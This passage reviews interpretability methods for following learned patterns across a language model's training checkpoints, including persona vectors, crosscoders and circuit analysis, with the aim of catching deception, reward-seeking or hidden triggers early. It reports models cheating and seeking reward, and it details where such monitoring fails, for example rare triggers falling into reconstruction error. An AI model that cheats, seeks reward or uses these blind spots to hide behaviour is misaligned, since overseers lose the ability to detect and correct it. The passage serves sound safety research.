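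$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Researchers have measured how far a model's activations move during fine-tuning along a direction that corresponds to a trait. In their experiments, larger movements went with larger changes in the trait, including changes that the training data had not been designed to cause.

They could also predict the effects of fine-tuning before it began. For each prompt in the training data, they compared the activations produced by the data's answer with those from the model's own answer. If the data's answers lay much further along the sycophancy direction, for instance, training on them was likely to make the model more sycophantic. The method can flag individual examples as well as whole datasets, sometimes including examples that look harmless to a reader.

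Beigi and colleagues used the same kind of vector in their study of cheating. The internal signs appeared a few steps before the corresponding answers to their questions. Suppressing the directions of these vectors reduced cheating by 26 percentage points and lowered accuracy on a separate coding test only from 61% to 59%. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the directions influenced the behaviour. But the suppression also made ordinary failures more common, so the team does not recommend it as a remedy.

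Studies of other kinds of behaviour offer similar evidence. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations on test questions before any harmful fine-tuning, and used them to explain 20% to 50% of the variation in how badly the fine-tuned model would answer different questions. But to fit the predictor, they needed the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. Biderman and colleagues describe work on memorisation in which checkpoints from partway through a run were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the final model would memorise. The early part of a run can therefore contain information that a developer would not get by training a smaller model to the end.

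A persona vector is also a summary measure, because it reduces a model's activations on many inputs to a single number. Its success shows that a summary can reveal an unwanted change as it happens if it is designed for the right trait. Its weakness, as with the questions about loopholes, is that someone has to think of the trait and describe it. It may also miss a trait that a model shows only in rare situations, because researchers average the movement along the vector over inputs they chose.

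Researchers could use a theory of which traits training favours to decide what to look for. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

Training on many kinds of task could favour a general habit of working out what the grader wants over tricks that work on only one kind. Suppose a model trains equally on 100 kinds of task, and each has its own trick for getting a high score. Training can reinforce any one trick on only 1% of tasks. The general habit could earn reward on all of them, so training could reinforce it up to a hundred times as often. If training were split equally between only two kinds of task, it could reinforce the habit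 at most twice as often as either trick.

If the prediction holds for large models, developers who make their training more varied would have a reason to test for reward-seeking before any sign of it appears. The framework is new, so other teams have had little time to test it. It also concerns the kinds of strategy training favours, so a developer would still need to measure a particular run to find out whether, and when, its model had adopted one.

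## Following one learned pattern from checkpoint to checkpoint

Suppose a developer finds a worrying pattern inside a model at step 50,000, changes the training data, and finds a similar pattern at step 60,000. Either the new data failed to remove the old pattern, or it removed that pattern and something else produced a new one with the same effect. ARC's plan to describe structure as it enters the weights and Hubinger's hope of catching deception while it is still forming both require distinguishing these two cases. This is hard because each training step changes nearly all the weights, so no pattern stays exactly as it was.

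### What "the same pattern" can mean

A researcher who says that a pattern has persisted could mean any of four things.

| Sameness of | What the two checkpoints have in common |
|---|---|
| Location | The same neurons or attention heads carry the pattern |
| Representation | The pattern occupies the same direction in the activations |
| Function | The pattern has the same effect on the output |
| Trigger | The same inputs activate the pattern |

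A learned pattern's location, function, direction and trigger can each change without the others. Some of the attention heads that Yin and Steinhardt followed began as induction heads and ended as function-vector heads, changing function but not location. A direction can change without affecting behaviour if training rotates a layer's activations and makes the matching change in every weight that reads them. A trigger can widen, for instance from the name "Barack" to any president's first name.

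A pattern's function is especially hard to determine because it depends on the rest of the model. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the readout, the matrix that scores each possible next token. They gave the words "The keys to the cabinet" to Pythia-1B as it was at step 1,000 of its training. The resulting activations favoured the incorrect "is" when scored with the readout from that step, but the same activations favoured "are" when scored with the readout from the end of training.

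The date at which a model learns a pattern can therefore depend on whether a researcher tracks the same information in the activations or the same effect on the output. In Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input, to tell singular subjects from plural ones. By step 512 the probe was almost always right, while the model's choice of verb was no better than chance. In small models, raising the learning rate of only the readout, which turns activations into output, closed such gaps sooner and hardly changed the final loss. A researcher who dates a pattern by its effect on the output may therefore be measuring when the readout learned to use the pattern, rather than when it appeared in the activations.

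Even comparing directions requires deciding how to align two checkpoints. On a set of sentences like the one about the keys, Pythia-1B's activations from step 1,000 gave the right verb 80% of the time with the readout from that step and 92.5% with the final readout. When the researchers first rotated the final readout to match the earlier one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%.

The same problem arises when researchers compare two models. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott asks what would make circuits in two different models the same circuit, and treats this as an unsolved problem. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) formally defines when two circuits are equivalent and when a model applies one circuit consistently across inputs.

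### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to find a feature before they can follow it. Most use dictionary learning, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes as a standard method for splitting vectors into the few unknown vectors that sum to them. Here the vectors being split are a model's activations, and the unknown vectors are its features.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a dictionary. For an input $x$ with activations $a(x)$, it calculates a strength for each feature $i$ and rebuilds the activations from the features' directions $d_i$:

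$$f_i(x) = \max\big(0,\; w_i \cdot a(x) + b_i\big), \qquad \hat a(x) = b_0 + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Its training loss is the squared difference between $a(x)$ and $\hat a(x)$, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty keeps all but a few strengths at zero for each input. Researchers can often guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most.

The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on its random seed, as Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025, so it is risky to train a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint and match up their features. If a feature at one checkpoint has no counterpart at the next, the model may have changed, or the second autoencoder may have divided up similar activations differently. A careful researcher would train several autoencoders with different seeds at a single checkpoint to see how many features fail to match when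 the model has not changed.

### One dictionary for every checkpoint

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning a single dictionary for all the checkpoints at once. It combines the activations from every checkpoint $c$ into one shared code, then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations with a separate decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\, a^c(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^c(x) = W^c_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^c_{\text{dec}}$$

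The function $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. Feature $i$ therefore has one strength $f_i(x)$ for each input, but its own direction $d_i^c$ at each checkpoint. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

$$L(x) = \sum_c \big\lVert a^c(x) - \hat a^c(x)\big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i^c\rVert$$

The penalty includes the length of $d_i^c$, called the decoder norm, because otherwise the crosscoder could make the penalty tiny by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate.

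Suppose a feature has decoder norms of 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 at steps 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, and a strength of 2 on some input. It contributes vectors of length 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 1.8 to the four reconstructions, and adds $3.8\lambda$ to the penalty. If the crosscoder also gave it a norm of 0.9 at step 500, before the model had the feature, the reconstruction there would get worse and the penalty would rise to $5.6\lambda$. Training the crosscoder therefore pushes the norm towards zero wherever the feature is absent. A researcher would conclude from these norms that the feature was just beginning to form at step 1,000 and had fully formed by step 2,000.

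The norms don't measure direction. Suppose the feature's vector, in two dimensions, is (0.9, 0) at step 2,000 and (0.18, 0.88) at step 4,000. Both vectors have a length of about 0.9, but the cosine between them is only 0.2, so the feature has turned by about 78 degrees. A monitor that kept measuring along the old direction would register only a fifth of the feature's strength. The same could happen if a developer extracts a persona vector at one checkpoint and keeps using it at later ones.

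Because of the shared code, a crosscoder identifies features mainly by their triggers. A feature can move to other neurons, change direction and grow stronger or weaker, but it keeps its number as long as roughly the same inputs activate it. If its trigger gradually widened, the crosscoder might record one feature fading while another grew, although a person would prefer to say that a single pattern had broadened. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found a few cases in which the crosscoder had split one concept between features with similar meanings and directions but slightly different triggers.

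### What happens to features during training

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 public checkpoints and 800 million tokens of text. To check the method, they trained probes to detect when each feature was active. The probes had lower error at checkpoints where the feature's decoder norm was larger (an average correlation of −0.87), so the norm is a good measure of how clearly the feature is present.

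Most features changed in one of two ways. Some existed in the random weights before training, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at different times after that, some abruptly and some gradually. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100.

Around step 1,000, most features changed direction so much that their new directions were nearly at right angles to their old ones. He and colleagues found that the readouts of Pythia models reorganise during the same period, from step 512 to about step 1,600. The overlap suggests that the early model changes its whole system of coordinates, though neither team tested whether one change causes the other. Features kept turning after step 1,000, but slowly enough that their final directions resembled those they had just after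 that step.

Most of the features that formed during training were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints, which Ge and colleagues take as evidence that models retain what they learn. That figure is a share of checkpoints, not of training time, and 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 10,000. A feature that appeared at step 14,000 and lasted until the end would have existed for 90% of training but in only 12 checkpoints.

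The team also looked for features that respond to a repeated token and help predict what followed it earlier. Most of these appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, whereas Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in Pythia models from around step 1,000. Both dates can be right, because researchers use "induction" both for a head that attends to the right position and for a direction in the middle layer that represents a particular repetition, which are different things.

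#### Measuring function as well

A feature can be present without doing anything useful. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured how much each feature contributed to a grammatical task, choosing the verb that agrees with its subject. They estimated the indirect effect (IE) of each feature, which is how far the model would shift away from the correct verb if the feature's strength were zero. They then compared a feature's effect at one checkpoint with its effects at all of them:

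$$\text{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

The researchers trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints from three models with about a billion weights each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. One Pythia set had checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. A feature that detects prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at these checkpoints, so nearly all of its influence came at the last one. Early in training, the most influential features often responded to word fragments, such as "-ans". Later ones responded to grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. New features kept gaining influence between 4 and 286 billion tokens, even though accuracy on the task had stopped improving.

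One feature, which responds to "man", scored 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at the three checkpoints. It influenced the choice of verb at the first, hardly at all at the second, and again at the third. It is the same feature throughout if we identify it by what triggers it, but its function disappeared and came back. Someone who had only the first and last checkpoints would have seen nothing unusual.

Features can also merge during training, which makes them harder to trace. After 6 billion tokens, BLOOM often had separate detectors for the same thing in different languages, and shared detectors later replaced many of them. If an English detector and a French detector become a single feature, both are its predecessors. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they chose, and that their gradient-based estimates do not guarantee a causal effect.

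#### Identity by descent

Another method identifies a feature by tracing it back through earlier checkpoints. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, trained an autoencoder at the first checkpoint, started the next checkpoint's autoencoder from its weights, and so on through the run. Each later autoencoder needed less than a twentieth of the usual training. With this method, feature 300 at one checkpoint is whatever feature 300 at the previous checkpoint became.

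The team applied this to Pythia-410M and several other models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Some features responded to the same word from the start. Others began as noise and gradually came to respond to a particular word or concept, and others shifted from one meaning to another. Most features formed gradually, and their directions often kept drifting after their meanings had settled.

A crosscoder would probably count a feature that shifts its meaning as two features, while this method counts it as one. That count may be wrong, because the autoencoder might have reused a free slot for something unrelated. Xu and colleagues justify the method with a theorem that a single small training step can change the activations only slightly. But Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the run, and the guarantee is a thousand times weaker over that distance.

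The method has a practical advantage for monitoring, because developers can run it while the model trains. A crosscoder needs all its checkpoints at once, so a developer who adds a checkpoint has to retrain the crosscoder and may get different features.

### Algorithms that outlast their parts

Larger patterns seem easier to follow than individual features. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights over 300 billion tokens of training. They found that an algorithm can persist while the attention heads that implement it change. Abilities and the kinds of component behind them also appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. They conclude that an analysis of a small model can still hold after further training and for larger models.

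Ge and colleagues saw something similar among features. In phrases such as "The teachers near the desk", Pythia-160M has to retain the information that the subject is plural, and it used different features to do this at different points in training. At first, the most influential feature was one that marked such phrases. At other times, two features that marked the end of the phrase took over, one of them more accurate than the other.

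This is encouraging for a general account of how models work, but it partly reflects how loosely researchers describe an algorithm. "Find the subject and match its number" fits many mechanisms, including some that would fail on different sentences. A more detailed description would help more in predicting rare failures, but it would probably hold at fewer checkpoints.

Circuit stability also differs between architectures and tasks. *Architecture, Not Scale* compares Pythia with Qwen2.5 and finds that circuits are more concentrated and more stable in models that use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation. Within the Qwen2.5 family, fact-recall circuits changed abruptly above a certain model size and collapsed to a single bottleneck. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* notes that researchers rarely check whether a circuit reappears when they retrain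 the same architecture from scratch.

### Keeping the function without the activations

All the dictionaries described so far aim to reproduce activations. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, tested how much this differs from reproducing the model's behaviour. They took seven language models at eight checkpoints each and used four standard methods to break the activations of six layers into components. They scaled each component by a number between 0 and 1, searching for values that reduced most of the components while keeping the model's predictions nearly the same. They then put the reduced activations back into the model and ran it on new text.

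The median setting kept 6.6% of the available components when the dials were chosen to preserve the predictions, and 73.0% when they were chosen to reproduce the activations. The smaller selection lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, but it reproduced almost none of the variation in the activations. Its reconstruction error was 0.96, on a scale where replacing every activation with the average scores 1.

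The explanation is that later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. For small errors, the change in the model's predictions is roughly

$$Q \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar\lambda\, R$$

where $R$ is the squared reconstruction error and $\bar\lambda$ measures how sensitive the rest of the model is to errors in those directions. An error of 1 where $\bar\lambda$ is 0.01 changes the predictions by 0.005. An error of only 0.01 where $\bar\lambda$ is 10 changes them by 0.05, ten times as much. A crosscoder that reproduces nearly all of the activations could therefore still leave out something important.

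Bernas and colleagues do not claim to follow individual concepts or to date when they first appear. They chose new dial settings at each checkpoint, so two equally good selections might have nothing in common. They also trained a map from earlier components to the final model's activations, but warn that a good match may reflect the map's flexibility as well as real continuity. This warning applies to any method that aligns checkpoints before comparing them, because a flexible enough map can make unrelated patterns look the same.

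### Changes after pre-training

Later phases of training may replace a mechanism without changing the answers. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied an unusually drastic case in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They compared two ordinary models with 7 billion weights each, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2, with versions that other researchers had retrained as diffusion models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right.

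They used only problems that both versions solved, 500 for each task and pair. In each version, they found the 1,000 connections between components that seemed to contribute most to the answer. The table shows roughly how many of these connections the two versions shared, calculated from the paper's overlap scores. It also shows the average layer of the important components before and after retraining.

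| Task | Shared, Qwen pair | Shared, LLaMA pair | Average layer, Qwen pair | Average layer, LLaMA pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out who received an object | 324 | 162 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Name a later year | 450 | 102 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reach a target number by arithmetic | 16 | 62 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Fill a gap in a text | 367 | 35 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

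Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining largely preserved the old mechanisms on the first two tasks, which a model can solve from left to right, and reorganised them on the other two. The positions of the important components support this fairly well, since they moved about ten layers earlier on the last two tasks. The shared connections do not support it, because the Qwen pair shared more connections when filling gaps than when working out who received an object, and the LLaMA pair shared few on any task. The researchers also did not compare this retraining with ordinary further training, so it is unclear how much of the change is due to diffusion.

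The small overlap in connections shows that the location has changed, but the same algorithm could have moved, as in the circuits that Tigges and colleagues followed. Even so, both versions gave the right answer to the arithmetic while sharing hardly any of their most important connections, so an analysis of a base model may no longer apply after post-training.

### Why rare patterns escape

A crosscoder is least reliable for anomalous behaviour because researchers train it on ordinary text. A pattern that activates on one token in a billion would occur, on average, less than once in the 800 million tokens that Ge and colleagues used. One that activates on one token in a million would occur about 800 times, but would affect only about 800 of the roughly 390,000 updates to the crosscoder.

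A limited dictionary also favours common patterns. Suppose one feature is active on one token in a thousand and reduces the loss by 1 each time, after allowing for the sparsity penalty. A second is active on one token in a million and reduces the loss by 10. On average, the first reduces the loss by 0.001 per token and the second by only 0.00001. If there is room for only one of them, the crosscoder will achieve a lower loss with the first, even if the second represents a hidden trigger. The rare pattern then becomes part of the reconstruction error, and nobody can follow it across checkpoints because it has no feature number.

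Researchers may also discard rare features on purpose. Xu and colleagues excluded features with very low activation because they seemed to have no meaning. This is sensible when studying how ordinary concepts form, but it could also exclude a feature that activates only on unusual inputs.

Adding suspicious text to the training data would help only if someone could guess what to add. For one part of the model, He and colleagues avoid this problem by training their crosscoder directly on the readout's weights. This covers every token in the vocabulary, however rare, and requires no sample of text. But each row of the readout concerns a single token, while a hidden trigger is more likely to depend on a combination of words or circumstances. Recognising such a combination depends on the layers below.

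A pattern can also form and vanish between checkpoints. The last eight checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used are nearly 14,000 steps apart, so a pattern that lasted only 2,000 steps in that period would have had about a one in seven chance of being present at any of them. It would have appeared in the public checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart, but the compute needed to train a crosscoder rises in proportion to the number of checkpoints. During fine-tuning, an important change such as emergent misalignment can take place within a few dozen steps.

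Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *LensLapse*, give an example of what a sparse selection of checkpoints can hide. They prompted Pythia-70M with "The capital of Japan is the city of" at 38 checkpoints. "Tokyo" first became the model's top prediction at step 8,000, but ranked lower for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000. It was the top prediction at only 10 of the 38, including the last. Someone who tested the model only at step 8,000 and at the end would have concluded that it learned the fact once and kept it. The predictions alone cannot show whether the later "Tokyo" came from the same mechanism as the first.

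The choice of checkpoints can change the overall result. He and colleagues trained a crosscoder on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-1B's readout and found that 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the figure fell to 0.02%.

A pattern that vanishes before training ends cannot directly cause anything the finished model does, so for some purposes a developer can ignore it. But it might have helped a lasting pattern form, as induction heads may help function-vector heads form. A pattern that seems to have vanished might also only have weakened, and could return quickly under the right conditions, as cheating did in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues.

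### A test with a known history

Ge, Bayazit, Xu and their colleagues each studied patterns whose true history nobody knew, so they could check their results only against one another and against the model's behaviour. A better test would use a pattern whose history the researchers controlled. They could start training a model to respond to a rare phrase at step 20,000, change the phrase at step 40,000, and start training the model to stop responding at step 60,000. A second team, not told about the phrase, would receive the checkpoints and some ordinary text, and would report which patterns appeared, changed and disappeared, and when.

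The second team's claims about identity should also be testable by experiment. If the team claims that a direction at step 30,000 has become a different direction at step 50,000, removing the later direction from the later checkpoint should stop the response to the rare phrase and leave other behaviour unchanged. This should work better than removing the old direction, which is what a developer without a tracking method would try. The result should also hold when the team trains its crosscoder with another random seed or uses a different selection of checkpoints.

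The researchers could then repeat the experiment with phrases that occur once in a thousand, a million and a billion tokens, and with responses that last for different numbers of steps. This would show how rare or brief a pattern can be before the method can no longer follow it. A developer would learn little about the anomalies that matter most for safety from success with common patterns alone.
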